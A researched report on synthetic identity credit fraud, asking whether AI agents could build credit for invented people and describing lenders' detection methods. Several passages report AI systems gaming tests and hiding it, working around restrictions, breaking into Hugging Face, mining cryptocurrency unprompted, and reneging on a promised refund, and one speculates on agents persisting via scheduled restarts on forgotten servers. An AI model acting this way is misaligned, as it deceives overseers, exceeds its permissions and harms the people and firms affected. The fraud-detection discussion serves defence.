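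Missed payments become more likely when an agent runs many accounts. Ten cards require 120 payments over a year, and an agent that is 99 percent reliable would have only a 30 percent chance of making them all. With the New Jersey ring's 25,000 cards, it would miss about 250 payments a month. A fraud ring could easily tolerate that because each miss would damage only one invented person's record, but an agent with a single account would be damaging the only record it has.

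Vending-Bench (2025), a simulation by Andon Labs, measures how agents behave over a long stretch of dull work. A model runs an imaginary vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending its five runs with an average of about $2,200, against about $840 for a human who tried it once. But every model failed in some runs. In one, the agent wrongly decided that the business had closed, then treated the continuing $2 charge as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The failures did not clearly coincide with a model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would not have prevented them.

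A model from 2024 ruined its run by misreading a recurring $2 charge, which is about as simple as a financial obligation can be. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in the harder second version of the test, which covers a simulated year, partly by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay it. Agents have therefore become much better at staying on task over a simulated year. But a simulated year takes far less than a real year to run, and a simulated supplier never changes its website or asks the owner to call.

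Criminals already use AI to run large numbers of fake people, though not to build credit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to play members on its network of more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which had sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 500 each, to at least 25,000 people. The personas followed a planned sequence from first contact, and the software flagged customers who had become suspicious.

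This is the best evidence that a small organization can maintain thousands of false characters at once. The New Jersey ring needed many people for a similar number. But a dating persona only has to convince one person at a time, for days or weeks, and can be dropped with little loss if it fails. An invented borrower has to stay consistent for months across lenders' records, which keep old addresses.

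### Staying in operation

The agent also has to last as long as the financial account. If a criminal runs the agent, this mostly requires paying for a model and replacing it if the provider cuts off access. Anthropic banned everyone it could link to the cases in its report, but in one case, which concerned biological research, the banned operator was back within days. A monthly payment schedule can survive an interruption of that length.

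An agent acting for no one is in a much weaker position. If it runs on a company's model over the internet, the company can cut it off, and somebody has to keep paying. To run independently, it would need a copy of a capable model and rented or stolen machines to run it on. *SOCK* (2025), a test of whether models can copy themselves and persist, found that the models had trouble keeping track of what they were doing and making decisions as a group. Persistence was also among the weakest areas in AISI's tests.

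METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed the most capable agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that these agents could plausibly start small unauthorized deployments but not make them highly robust.

For building credit, how long an unauthorized agent lasts matters more than how large it grows. Six months is a long time to go unnoticed on somebody else's machines, but the agent would not need to run continuously. It could run for a few minutes a month if something reliably restarted it, such as a scheduled task on a forgotten server. Automatic payments would continue even while the agent was off, so the account could outlast the agent for a while, though nobody would then be using the account or benefiting from its record.

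### Mail, phones and live people

Some steps still happen outside the computer. Lenders send cards and letters to an address, and a customer may have to answer a phone call, appear on live video or visit a branch. The New Jersey ring used 1,800 addresses, which shows how much effort it put into receiving mail.

ID Analytics estimated that only slightly more than half of synthetic applicants apply online, which also suggests a limit on how much agents could do themselves. A purely digital agent could not have used the branches and other offline channels that the rest chose. However, the estimate dates from 2019 or earlier, and online applications have become more common since. The fraudsters may also have gone to a branch because it was easy for them, not because online lenders turned them away.

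An agent can hire people for physical tasks. The dating studio did this with gig workers, whose profiles made up about a quarter of those users saw. They took the live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do. If the same proportion held across the whole network, perhaps 1,500 real people would have worked alongside the 4,700 personas. The studio paid these workers by the message, call or follow, so each needed to know only a small part of the business.

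Andon Labs has tried a legitimate version. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with an AI agent as manager and human employees to serve customers. The company signed the three-year lease. A landlord, like a lender, wants somebody who can owe money, and an agent can't, however well it manages a shop.

Hired helpers reduce the physical obstacle but bring back some of the risks of an ordinary conspiracy. They cost money, may cheat the agent, and can talk to the police. Some may not know what they are part of, like the cardholders in the New Jersey case, but a person who receives bank cards at home in several strangers' names has a fairly good reason to ask questions.

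### Why an agent would want credit

A criminal has an obvious motive to build up credit. The usual argument is that an agent acting for no one would have a motive too, because money is useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that very capable AI systems would tend to seek resources and their own survival whatever their other goals, an idea called instrumental convergence.

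Suppose an agent can end up in one of four situations, and three of them are reachable only with a credit line. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four, there is a three-quarters chance that it will favor getting the credit line first. The more outcomes credit opens up, the higher that chance becomes. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed this kind of reasoning into formal theorems in 2021.

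Critics dispute both the assumption and the conclusion. Developers mostly train real agents to do what users ask and stay within limits, so the agents' preferences are not random. The toy calculation also leaves out the effort of getting credit and the risk of being shut down for trying. J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, examined the argument in 2024 using decision theory. He found that even agents with randomly chosen desires tend only to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open later, but have no general tendency to acquire resources.

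Gallow's result weakens the case that an agent would hoard money, but it is less reassuring about credit. An unused credit line costs little to keep and can buy almost anything for sale, so its value lies almost entirely in the choices it keeps open. How much this matters depends on whether trained agents plan far enough ahead, and independently enough, for choices they might have in a year to affect what they do now.

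The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about trained agents than either argument. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had communicated and collaborated covertly before the attack. METR found that about 700 agents took part. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

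AISI found related behavior in models from more than one company. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models the institute tested for cheating on cyber tasks did so, and that most would not admit it when asked. Two weeks later, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's tests.

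On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

In the incidents where the agents' aims are known, they were pursuing tasks that people had given them, by means that nobody had approved. None of these reports describes agents trying to become rich. This isn't reassuring, because a task can give an agent a reason to borrow. An agent told to keep a struggling business open might apply for a card in the owner's name, and the owner might not learn of the debt until the bill came. The agent would apply because the card would help with its task, which is much the same reason that the July agents went looking for the scoring rules.

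Researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that an experimental agent called ROME diverted computing power during training to mine cryptocurrency, without any instruction to do so. Security alerts exposed the mining. The episode is weak evidence of a lasting desire for funds, because the agent had no evident plan for the proceeds and this kind of training rewards a model for trying many odd actions. But it does show that an agent can find a money-making activity that nobody suggested.

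There is no publicly documented case of an AI agent seeking credit for itself. The loan from Bank of Bots does not count, because a human operator backed it. A case could have gone unnoticed, since an application that an agent submits in a real person's name looks like that person's own. But companies have published embarrassing accounts of their agents' behavior this year, and none of them describes unauthorized borrowing.

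### Whether waiting for credit makes sense

Even an agent that wanted money might consider credit a poor way to get it. It would have to wait six months for a score, and a first card may have a limit of only a few hundred dollars. If a processor that can run a capable model rents for $3 an hour, a $500 limit pays for about a week. Larger models need several processors at once, so the same limit would last a day or so.

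Theft is much faster. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group of data thieves who used AI to get from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. One of them spent about three weeks using AI model access stolen from another company. An agent with the same abilities could get computing power the same day, without an identity, a mailing address or a payment record.

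Earning also has an advantage over borrowing, because repaid credit does not make an agent richer. It only lets the agent spend next month's income this month, for a fee. An agent with a steady income hardly needs a small credit limit, and without income it cannot keep up the repayments that a higher limit depends on. A borrower comes out ahead only by defaulting, which makes the identity useless for years.

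An agent that hoped to keep running for a long time would have more reason to keep a bank account than to build a credit history. Theft attracts more attention than good repayment, and three weeks of stolen access is much shorter than the life of a well-kept account. The agent would need a dependable way to receive money and pay for services, but it could have that without borrowing. Credit would become attractive mainly for a large purchase that the agent could not cover from its earnings, and a credit limit high enough for that usually takes years of borrowing to reach.

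The calculation is different for a criminal, who plans to default from the beginning. The New Jersey ring caused confirmed losses of about $29,000 per identity. A criminal can live on other income while the accounts mature, and if software maintains them, a thousand identities need little more daily attention than ten. Addresses, hired helpers and complicit merchants still cost roughly as much per identity as before. AI would therefore help a newcomer less than a ring that already had those things but lacked the staff to maintain the accounts.

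Given agents' current abilities and limits, an agent acting for no one seems unlikely to try building credit from nothing first. It would be easier to keep using financial standing that someone else has built. A small company whose owner has lost interest may still have a bank account, a card with a useful limit and ten years of paid invoices, and an agent that handles its paperwork has the passwords.

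## What banks and bureaus check when someone applies

Anyone who builds credit from nothing has to apply for it, usually several times, whereas an AI agent that takes over a neglected company's card does not. Each application gives a lender a chance to notice if the applicant does not exist. The lender, or a company working for it, compares the application with records held elsewhere. A mismatch is a signal that fraud is more likely, but it doesn't prove fraud. Some signals are much stronger than others, and nearly all of them also flag some genuine applicants.

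### The Social Security match

The most direct check is to verify the applicant's Social Security number with the Social Security Administration. The agency's older service took days because it required a signature on paper, so in 2018 Congress ordered an electronic version, now called eCBSV. The agency launched it for a pilot group in June 2020 and opened it to all eligible firms in February 2022.

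The Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* describes how lenders can verify an applicant's Social Security number. The applicant first consents, which can be done with an electronic signature. The lender then sends the applicant's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and the agency immediately reports whether they match its records. It also reports if its records show that the number's holder has died.

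An invented person tends to fail this check because the name, birth date and number never belonged to the same person. If the number is a child's, the agency has the child's name and birth date on record. If the agency never issued the number, it has no record to match.

A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because an ordinary identity thief who has all three of a real person's details will also get a "yes". The Social Security Administration warns lenders in its *eCBSV User Agreement* that the answer "does not provide proof or confirmation of identity".

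A mismatch can also be innocent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 16 firms that were current or potential users of the service. *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (GAO, 2024) reports that ten of them complained that a bare "no" was hard to interpret, because it could mean fraud, a typing error, or a name the applicant uses but never registered with the agency. One firm had limited its use of the service because it could lead the firm to turn away legitimate customers.

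Agency officials told GAO that they had no plans to give more detail in their answers. The matching allows for common typing errors, and they worried that fuller answers would help fraudsters exploit that tolerance. They have since changed their minds, and now specify which detail failed when the answer is "no". This should help lenders a good deal, because a wrong surname alone is common among recently married people, while a wrong name and a wrong birth date together are much harder to explain.

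How much fraud the service stops depends on how many lenders use it. In the 2024 fiscal year, 21 firms submitted 58 million checks, according to the Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)*. Some firms make checks for other lenders, so the service covers more than 21 lenders. But several firms told GAO they had cut back as fees rose, mostly by checking only riskier customers or products.

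The Social Security Administration's *Notice of Tier Subscription Expansion and Fee Decrease* lowered the price at every level in response to low use. Since April 2025, a firm has paid $5,100 a year for up to 10,000 checks, or 51 cents each if it uses them all. At the top level, 200 million checks cost about $5.9 million, or 3 cents each. A small lender can avoid the high unit price by going through a larger service provider.

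The law restricts the service to financial institutions and companies acting for them. Mobile phone companies cannot use it to check their own customers, and officials told GAO that they were not considering a change. Yet synthetic identity fraud seems to be common in telecoms. FICO's *Understanding Synthetic Identity Fraud and How to Prevent It* cites a report by SentiLink, a fraud-detection company, which put the average rate there at 2.23 percent in the second half of 2025.

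GAO also found that the agency had set no goals for the service's use and did not measure its effect on fraud. Officials said their main aim was to recover the service's cost. So after more than six years of operation, there is no public count of how many synthetic identities the most promising check has detected.

### A short record for a long life

Most middle-aged Americans appear in many records. An invented person has no records from before the fraudster's first application, so lenders compare the length of the credit file with the applicant's stated age. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a 40-year-old whose file is six months old. The comparison is much less useful when the stated age is 19, because a real 19-year-old would also have a short file.

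The Federal Reserve's 2019 list of common characteristics also includes a Social Security number issued after 2011, when the Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random. This signal is still fairly useful for adults because most Americans get a number soon after birth, and those born since the change are at most 15. An adult with a recent number is therefore usually an immigrant or someone who applied late. From mid-2029, ordinary 18-year-olds will have randomized numbers, and the signal will gradually become less useful.

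The list also includes the use of secured credit, for which the borrower leaves a deposit. This is already a weak sign, because financial advisers commonly recommend secured cards to honest people with no credit history.

In research that FF News reported in 2025, TransUnion looked outside the credit system at "living characteristics" such as relatives, vehicles, voter registration and property. Between 30 and 50 percent of synthetic identities had no known relatives and no vehicle registration, and identities with these gaps were up to seven times as likely to be synthetic. Missing voter registration and property ownership records were also warning signs. Steve Yin, who runs TransUnion's fraud business, said such characteristics were "not a definitive solution" and could not confirm on their own that a person was real.

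If the signal occurs in 42 percent of synthetic identities and is seven times as common among them as among genuine ones, it occurs in 6 percent of genuine identities. Seven is TransUnion's upper limit, so some signals of this kind must be weaker.

TransUnion also found that none of the synthetic identities it analyzed had an open bankruptcy. This hardly helps a lender identify them, because very few real applicants have one either. A signal is useful only to the extent that it is more common among synthetic identities than among real people.

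According to the SentiLink report cited by FICO, the strongest signal is a "better-matching" Social Security number, which means that past records tie the applicant's name and birth date more closely to another number than to the one on the application. This works well against real people who use a new number to hide a bad credit record, but it should work less well against a wholly invented person, who has no other number to find. An honest applicant who mistypes one digit will also trigger the signal, but the lender can ask them to enter the number again.

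### Details shared with other applicants

A fraudster who manages many identities has to receive mail, answer phones and go online for all of them. Doing this separately for each identity is expensive, so some details recur. Link analysis looks for these repetitions: several names with one Social Security number, several applicants at one address or phone number, or a series of applications from one device or internet connection. It can also connect a new application to one the lender has already turned down. SentiLink ranked links to other high-risk applications as the second-strongest signal.

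The Federal Reserve also lists more specific patterns, such as an address near a large international airport or a shipping area, or a group of authorized users who share a card account but have no surname or city in common. Such a group may mean that one invented person's account is giving others a credit history.

A repeated detail is suspicious only if honest people seldom share it. Two names with the same Social Security number are hard to explain except by error or fraud, but most couples share an address. The New Jersey ring had roughly four identities for each address, no more than an ordinary family. Students in a dormitory share an address and often an internet connection, and mobile networks can make thousands of unrelated customers appear to share one connection.

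Link analysis also depends on how many applications the searcher can see. A bank that looks only at its own applicants will miss an identity if the others in the same scheme apply elsewhere. The USA PATRIOT Act allows financial institutions to share customer information with each other to detect money laundering, but the Federal Reserve found them hesitant to share information about fraud. They worry about helping competitors, damaging their reputations and breaking privacy rules. Small banks lose the most when information isn't shared, since they have the fewest applicants to compare.

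Credit bureaus see applications to many lenders, so they can measure how quickly someone applies as well as the overlap between applications. TransUnion sells lenders a real-time check on how quickly someone is making loan inquiries and opening accounts. Fraudsters who apply repeatedly until a lender approves them will stand out, and so will people in sudden financial trouble. TransUnion advertises the check as a way to stop "malicious, synthetic or credit-hungry borrowers". The difference between these groups may not matter much to a lender that wants to avoid losses, but it matters a great deal for measuring synthetic identity fraud, because the same flag covers real people who badly need money.

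### Documents, faces and devices

The checks described so far compare one set of data with another. A lender can also ask the applicant for evidence, such as a photograph of a driver's license and a selfie. Software checks whether the license looks genuine and whether the two faces match. A "liveness" check then tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph or video.

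A fabricated person has no genuine license and no face of their own, but a face match shows only that the applicant looks like the picture on the document, so it is no more reliable than the document. Checking documents has become harder as software has made forgeries cheaper, and FICO now advises lenders to add face and liveness checks because documents alone are no longer enough. FICO gives no figures for how often any of these checks catches an invented person.

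Scans of real licenses are also a problem. *Bank ID vendor traced to a dark web license sale* (Pape, September 2026) reported that the journalist Brian Krebs's website had traced 153 million license scans to IDScan.net, a company whose products connect to the systems of banks and credit unions. The company then removed the web pages that named those connections. Stolen scans are most directly useful for ordinary identity theft, but they also weaken the assumption that someone who can produce an image of a license is probably its owner.

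Device checks look at the applicant's phone or computer and whether other applicants have used it. An email address can also help, since years of use are mild evidence that a real person is behind it. In September 2026, Equifax (2026) launched a score for email addresses as part of a pair of products against automated fraud. Honest people very often have new addresses, so an old address is stronger evidence in an applicant's favor than a new one is against them.

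### What the published tests measured

The most quoted figure on detection dates from 2019, when ID Analytics reported that fraud models built to catch traditional identity theft had failed to flag 85 to 95 percent of likely synthetic applicants. Those models were designed to detect thieves who act quickly, so they missed synthetic applicants, who can wait.

ID Analytics had to decide which applicants were synthetic before it could count the misses, and it sold products that made that decision. Its figure therefore measures how often the older models' results differed from those of a newer method. If some of the suspects were real people with unusual records, the older models were correct not to flag them. The gap is so wide that the basic finding probably holds anyway, but lenders have had seven years to replace the models it describes.

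A credit union, which is a bank owned by its customers, had a more encouraging result. Its machine learning tool flagged about 85 percent of synthetic applications in early tests, according to a 2020 Federal Reserve paper quoted by National Mortgage News. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different applicants and use different definitions of a synthetic identity. The credit union's figure also leaves out how many genuine applicants the tool flagged, which matters because a tool could catch every synthetic application by flagging all applications.

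Such tests are hard to do well because nobody has a reliable list of which past applicants were invented, and lenders book many bust-outs as ordinary bad debts. According to GAO, financial institutions filed only about 3,000 suspicious activity reports on synthetic identities in 2021, covering $182 million. Auriemma's loss estimate for 2016 implied roughly 400,000 cases. Even if the real number was only 40,000, the reports would cover less than a tenth of the cases.

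Refusals leave even less evidence, because a lender that turns away a suspicious applicant seldom finds out whether the person was real. An invented applicant disappears, and so does a genuine one who is offended or goes to another bank. A lender can therefore believe for years that its fraud checks are rarely wrong.

Research on synthetic identities can also be circular. If a company trains a model to flag short files with few outside records as synthetic, and then studies the flagged identities, it will find that synthetic identities have short files and few outside records. When TransUnion announced its findings on relatives and vehicles, it did not explain how it had determined which identities were synthetic, so it is hard to tell how much this problem affects those findings.

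### The odds that a flagged applicant is invented

A good signal can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because synthetic (invented) applicants are rare. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, of which 500 are synthetic, an illustrative rate of 0.5 percent. A signal appears in 42 percent of synthetic applicants and 6 percent of genuine ones, so its likelihood ratio, the first figure divided by the second, is 7.

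| Applicants | Synthetic | Genuine | Share that is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| With the first signal | 210 | 5,970 | 3.4% |
| With a second, independent signal too | 88 | 358 | 20% |

Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. At the start there is 1 synthetic applicant for every 199 genuine ones. A likelihood ratio of 7 changes the odds to 7 to 199, so the probability that the applicant is synthetic is 7 / (7 + 199), or about 3.4 percent. A second independent signal of the same strength multiplies the odds by 7 again, to 49 to 199, which raises the probability to 49 / (49 + 199), or about 20 percent.

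The first signal flags 97 real people for every 3 synthetic applicants. Requiring both signals lowers the share of real people among those flagged to four out of five, but it misses most of the fraud, since only 88 of the 500 synthetic applicants show both.

The starting rate matters as much as the signal. At SentiLink's telecoms rate of 2.23 percent, the first signal alone would give a probability of about 14 percent, so a phone company could reasonably be more suspicious than a bank that saw the same evidence.

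The credit union's result doesn't include how often its tool wrongly flagged genuine applicants. By the same arithmetic, if the tool caught 85 percent of the 500 synthetic applicants and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the genuine ones, about 30 percent of flagged applicants would be synthetic. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the genuine ones, the share would be about 8 percent.

Refusing applicants over a 3.4 percent chance of fraud can make commercial sense for a lender. If each of the 210 synthetic applicants eventually cost the lender $15,000, Auriemma's average for 2016, the loss would be $3.15 million, or about $530 for each of the 5,970 genuine people with the same signal. A lender that expects to earn less than this from a typical new customer would do better to refuse the whole group than to accept it unchecked.

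A further check is cheaper than either choice. The smallest annual eCBSV subscription costs $5,100 and would cover all 6,180 flagged applicants. Some honest applicants would give up at the extra step, and others would get a false "no". But the lender would be using the signal only as a reason to check again, and a probability of 3.4 percent justifies little more than that.

### Signals with a common cause

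The jump from 3.4 to 20 percent depends on the two signals being independent, which real signals rarely are. Independence here means that having the first signal makes the second no more likely, whether the person is genuine or synthetic.

A woman who moved to the United States last year at the age of 40 might have a recent Social Security number and a credit file only a few months old. She might also have no relatives in American records, not yet have bought a car and be unable to register to vote. All five facts result from her move, but a lender that counted them as separate pieces of evidence would be almost certain that her identity was fake.

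Suppose that, among applicants who show the first signal, the second appears in 60 percent of the synthetic ones and 30 percent of the genuine ones. The second signal then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, so it raises the odds that the applicant is synthetic from 7:199 to 14:199. The probability is now 6.6 percent, compared with 20 percent if the signals were independent. If the two signals always appeared together, the second would add nothing.

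A statistical model can learn such overlaps if it has enough examples of applicants known to be real or invented, but lenders lack those examples. It is therefore safer to combine signals that have different causes. The Social Security match helps because it should distinguish a recent immigrant with a valid number from an invented person whose credit file is equally short. The Federal Reserve also recommends combining several sets of data, because relying only on the length of a credit history would put some legitimate customers at a disadvantage.

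### Genuine people who look invented

Immigrants are the clearest case, and confirmation from Social Security will not help all of them. Some have no Social Security number, and others have several surnames that different offices have recorded differently. The Federal Reserve also mentions people who have recently left prison or poverty and only just gained access to credit. A former prisoner may have an old file with nothing recent in it, or no file at all, and may be living at an address that many other applicants have used.

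Young adults are easier to recognize, because a short file is normal at their age and their parents usually appear in other records. They still tend to have no car or property and to share addresses and internet connections. A model that takes age into account will treat many of them fairly, unlike one that simply penalizes thin files.

Lenders can also come to suspect a whole group. A TransUnion presentation (2025) showed that serious card arrears had risen among Canadians with middling credit scores and less than two years of credit history. It concluded that the cause was likely to be bad actors more than legitimate newcomers to credit. That is possible, since synthetic identities naturally have short credit histories. But newcomers also have lower savings and less secure jobs, and lenders had been recruiting them aggressively, which could also explain the rise. If TransUnion is wrong,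 lenders that act on its conclusion will treat honest people's money troubles as evidence that their identities are fake.

### The bureaus' new scores

The credit bureaus now sell scores that combine such signals into one number. In the United States, Equifax (2026) launched Synthetic Identity Risk on January 23, 2026. This machine learning product is meant to find patterns that older methods may miss. On April 27, Equifax Canada (2026) introduced a Synthetic Identity Score from 1 to 999 that estimates how likely an identity is to be synthetic.

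Carl Davies, who heads Equifax Canada's fraud business, said that unlike a credit score, the company's new score helps to establish "whether a person is real in the first place". The company says the score draws on data from several industries, which should reveal links that no single lender could find.

A lender that uses a score still has to choose a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more invented people but also wrongly flags more real ones. To choose sensibly, the lender needs to know how many of each it would flag at each cut-off, and Equifax Canada's announcement doesn't give those figures.

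The bureaus are also in an awkward position as sellers. They automatically create a file after a first application, which lets an invented person start building a credit record, and lenders then pay them to find out which files describe real people. The bureaus have the widest view of the data, so they may well be the right companies for this work. But they have little commercial reason to publish results that would let customers compare their products.

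### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

US law on credit refusals is written for real people who may want to know why they were rejected. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a bureau's report must tell them so, name the bureau, and explain that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. Regulation B separately entitles credit applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal (an "adverse action" in legal terms).

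The reporting law's duty to give notice extends beyond loans. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a couple whose joint application for a checking account fails because of one partner's score on QualiFile, a tool for screening new account holders. It is not obvious to banks which partner should receive the notice.

A lender that refused someone solely because of a fraud tool's result might be unable to give a lawful explanation. Companies sell many of these tools only as a prompt for further checks, and the data behind them may not appear in the report that the applicant has a right to see. The lender would have to investigate further, find another valid reason or approve the application.

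On October 20, 2026, TransUnion announced new scores for synthetic fraud and for credit washing, in which borrowers dispute genuine debts as fraudulent. The scores come "with adverse action capability", according to Baystreet.ca's *TransUnion Climbs on New Product*, and TransUnion designed them for decisions governed by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. McConvey (2026), in *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*, says they help lenders detect fraud and explain refusals. Oscilar, which sells risk-management software, is the first company to build the scores into its product, according to Targeted News Service.

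TransUnion calls the scores the first of their kind. Experian also advises lenders to look for fraud scores that come with reason codes, which are short standard explanations of what affected the result, so competing products seem likely. Reason codes help applicants who would otherwise get no useful answer, but they could also lead to more refusals, because a lender that can lawfully reject someone on a score has less reason to pay for a second look.

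When an application fails the Social Security match, the lender learns which detail was wrong, but Social Security Administration rules forbid it to tell the applicant. This keeps fraudsters from learning which detail to change. But a woman whose married name isn't in the agency's records may not find out that this is the problem, even though it would be simple to correct.

The right to dispute errors has a similar limit. It helps someone whose file contains another person's debts, or a child whose identification number was used to invent a borrower. But an immigrant whom a lender refuses because her file is only six months old may have no errors to dispute, and a correct report doesn't prove that she is a real person.

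## What banks and bureaus watch after an account is open

Once an invented applicant has an account, the lender can study how the customer uses it. There may be nothing wrong to find for months or years, because the person behind the account is trying to look like a good customer.

### Why sleeper accounts look normal

In 2019 the Federal Reserve cited a TransUnion estimate that, in an average lending portfolio, lenders had written off fewer than 30 percent of the accounts of likely synthetic identities. It inferred that the rest were temporarily showing the payment patterns of typical consumers.

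The estimate is a snapshot, so it doesn't show how many of those accounts would later bust out. TransUnion could count only the identities it suspected, and some of those may have belonged to real people with unusual files. Others may have belonged to people who used a false identity to get by and meant to keep paying. Still, lenders write off a far smaller share of ordinary accounts, so the suspects were very bad borrowers as a group, even though most were up to date.

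Many fraud checks look for activity much faster than a sleeper account's. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026), which tests artificial fraud data, describes typical fraud accounts as active for hours or days, with payments packed into bursts, and genuine accounts as long-lived, with scattered activity. A sleeper account fits the description of a genuine account.

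Good repayment is also poor evidence that the customer exists. Suppose a lender initially put the chance that an applicant was synthetic at 3.4 percent. Genuine customers and sleepers both nearly always pay on time in any given month, so after a year of on-time payments the chance is still about 3.4 percent, though the lender has probably raised the credit limit.

### Changes in spending and borrowing

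Lenders' software estimates how a customer will normally use an account and flags large departures from that pattern. The Federal Reserve recommends machine learning for this, but warns that the models need frequent recalibration because criminals change their tactics.

Banks and bureaus commonly track utilization, the balance divided by the credit limit. Suppose a cardholder with a $10,000 limit spends about $300 a month for a year and then spends $9,500 in a week, much of it on cash advances. Utilization jumps from 3 to 95 percent. Almost any model would flag this, but by then most of the money is gone. A genuine customer who has just lost a job can also produce the same pattern.

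Bureaus sell scores meant to give an earlier warning. Experian's *Bust-out fraud*, a page advertising one of them, points out that each account may look normal until the borrower abandons it, because the borrowing grows across the whole identity. If five cards from five lenders go from 10 to 40 percent utilization in the same month, no lender sees anything remarkable, but a bureau can see all five increases. Experian claims that detecting a bust-out even one month earlier could save a lender 20 percent of the loss, which would be $3,000 on Auriemma's average of $15,000. However, lenders usually update the bureaus about once a month, so a bust-out that takes a week may be over before it appears in the bureau's data.

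Lenders need to watch payments as well as purchases. The Federal Reserve describes fraudsters who pay off a full $20,000 balance with a bad check and spend the restored credit before the check bounces, which doubles the loss to $40,000. A lender can wait for an unusually large payment to clear before it restores the credit, but the delay will annoy some honest customers.

Strange behavior is not always fraud. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025), a study of a system for finding new types of card fraud, describes a card used for 16 payments to two small merchants, about one second apart, at around 10 p.m. Payments timed like that clearly come from software. Experts at a financial institution confirmed the case was highly unusual but could not tell whether it was fraud.

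### Monitoring for money laundering

Banks also have to look for money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from. *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021) divides it into three stages. In the first, placement, criminals put the money into the financial system, often as small cash deposits spread over several accounts and banks. They then move it around to hide its origin, and finally spend or invest it.

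Transaction monitoring looks for patterns such as many deposits just small enough to avoid a reporting rule, or money that leaves an account as soon as it arrives. Investigators can draw the payments as a graph, with a point for each account and an arrow for each payment, and search it for chains and loops. But *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023) notes that laundering schemes often cross banks and borders, so one bank may have records of only a few of the payments. Even very large flows can go unnoticed for years, as at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, which may have laundered $230 billion.

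A sleeper account has almost no pattern of this kind, because its holder buys small things and pays the bill. *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* gives the "non-transactional nature" of synthetic identity fraud as one reason this type of fraud has grown. Money laundering checks are more useful at the cash-out stage. In the New Jersey case, the bank accounts investigators traced had handled an average of about $355,000 each.

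### Link analysis in a small network

An account that looks normal on its own may have unusual connections to other accounts. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes the basic method for finding them. An analyst draws a graph of accounts, joins those that share a resource, finds the connected groups, and flags those with abnormal statistics.

Take seven invented card accounts at one bank:

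| Account | Phone number | Bill paid from | Device used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Bank account P | Laptop 1 |
| B | 2 | Bank account P | Laptop 2 |
| C | 3 | Bank account Q | Laptop 2 |
| D | 3 | Bank account R | Laptop 3 |
| E | 4 | Bank account S | Laptop 4 |
| F | 5 | Bank account S | Laptop 5 |
| G | 6 | Bank account T | Laptop 6 |

A and B pay their bills from the same bank account, B and C use the same laptop, and C and D have the same phone number. These links put A, B, C and D in one group, although A and D have no direct link. E and F form a second group because they share a bank account, and G isn't linked to anyone.

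The bank then compares the groups. E and F share a surname and opened their cards six years apart, so they are probably a couple. The four people in the first group have different surnames, claim to live in different cities, and all opened their cards within five weeks. That is odd enough to justify a closer look, even though all four pay on time. If D stops paying and the collections team finds nobody, the bank has a good reason to check A, B and C before they borrow more.

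The conclusion depends heavily on laptop 2. If it is a public library's computer, the link between B and C means very little, and the group splits into two pairs, each of which could be a couple or two roommates.

### A study of 25 million accounts

*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) applied a more elaborate version of this method to 90 days of data from a large online payment platform, with 25 million accounts and 43 million links. It separated "hard" links, such as a shared phone number, payment card, bank account or national ID, from "soft" links, such as a shared device, browser cookie or internet address.

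The method first merges all accounts joined by hard links into one unit, assuming that the same person or organization controls them. This reduced the 25 million accounts to 7.7 million units. The method then adds up the soft links between each pair of units, so two units that share several devices are more strongly connected than two that once used the same Wi-Fi. A program represents each unit as a list of 128 numbers, chosen so that units with similar connections get similar lists. A second program looks for dense clusters of units and leaves out isolated ones. Human analysts review the clusters, starting with the riskiest.

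In the invented network, the first step would merge A with B, C with D, and E with F. Laptop 2 would then be a soft link between the first two pairs.

Liu reports that the method found about twice as many of the known fraudulent accounts as a search for hard links alone, while precision (the share of flagged accounts that were fraudulent) stayed high. Some clusters shared devices and internet addresses but no phone numbers or cards, so a search for hard links would have missed them. Liu identified these clusters as synthetic identity fraud.

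Liu describes the results less exactly than the data, giving no figures for precision and no starting point for the doubling, which could be from 10 to 20 percent or from 40 to 80. The test also counts only fraud that the platform already knew about, so it can't measure how many undiscovered sleepers the method finds or misses.

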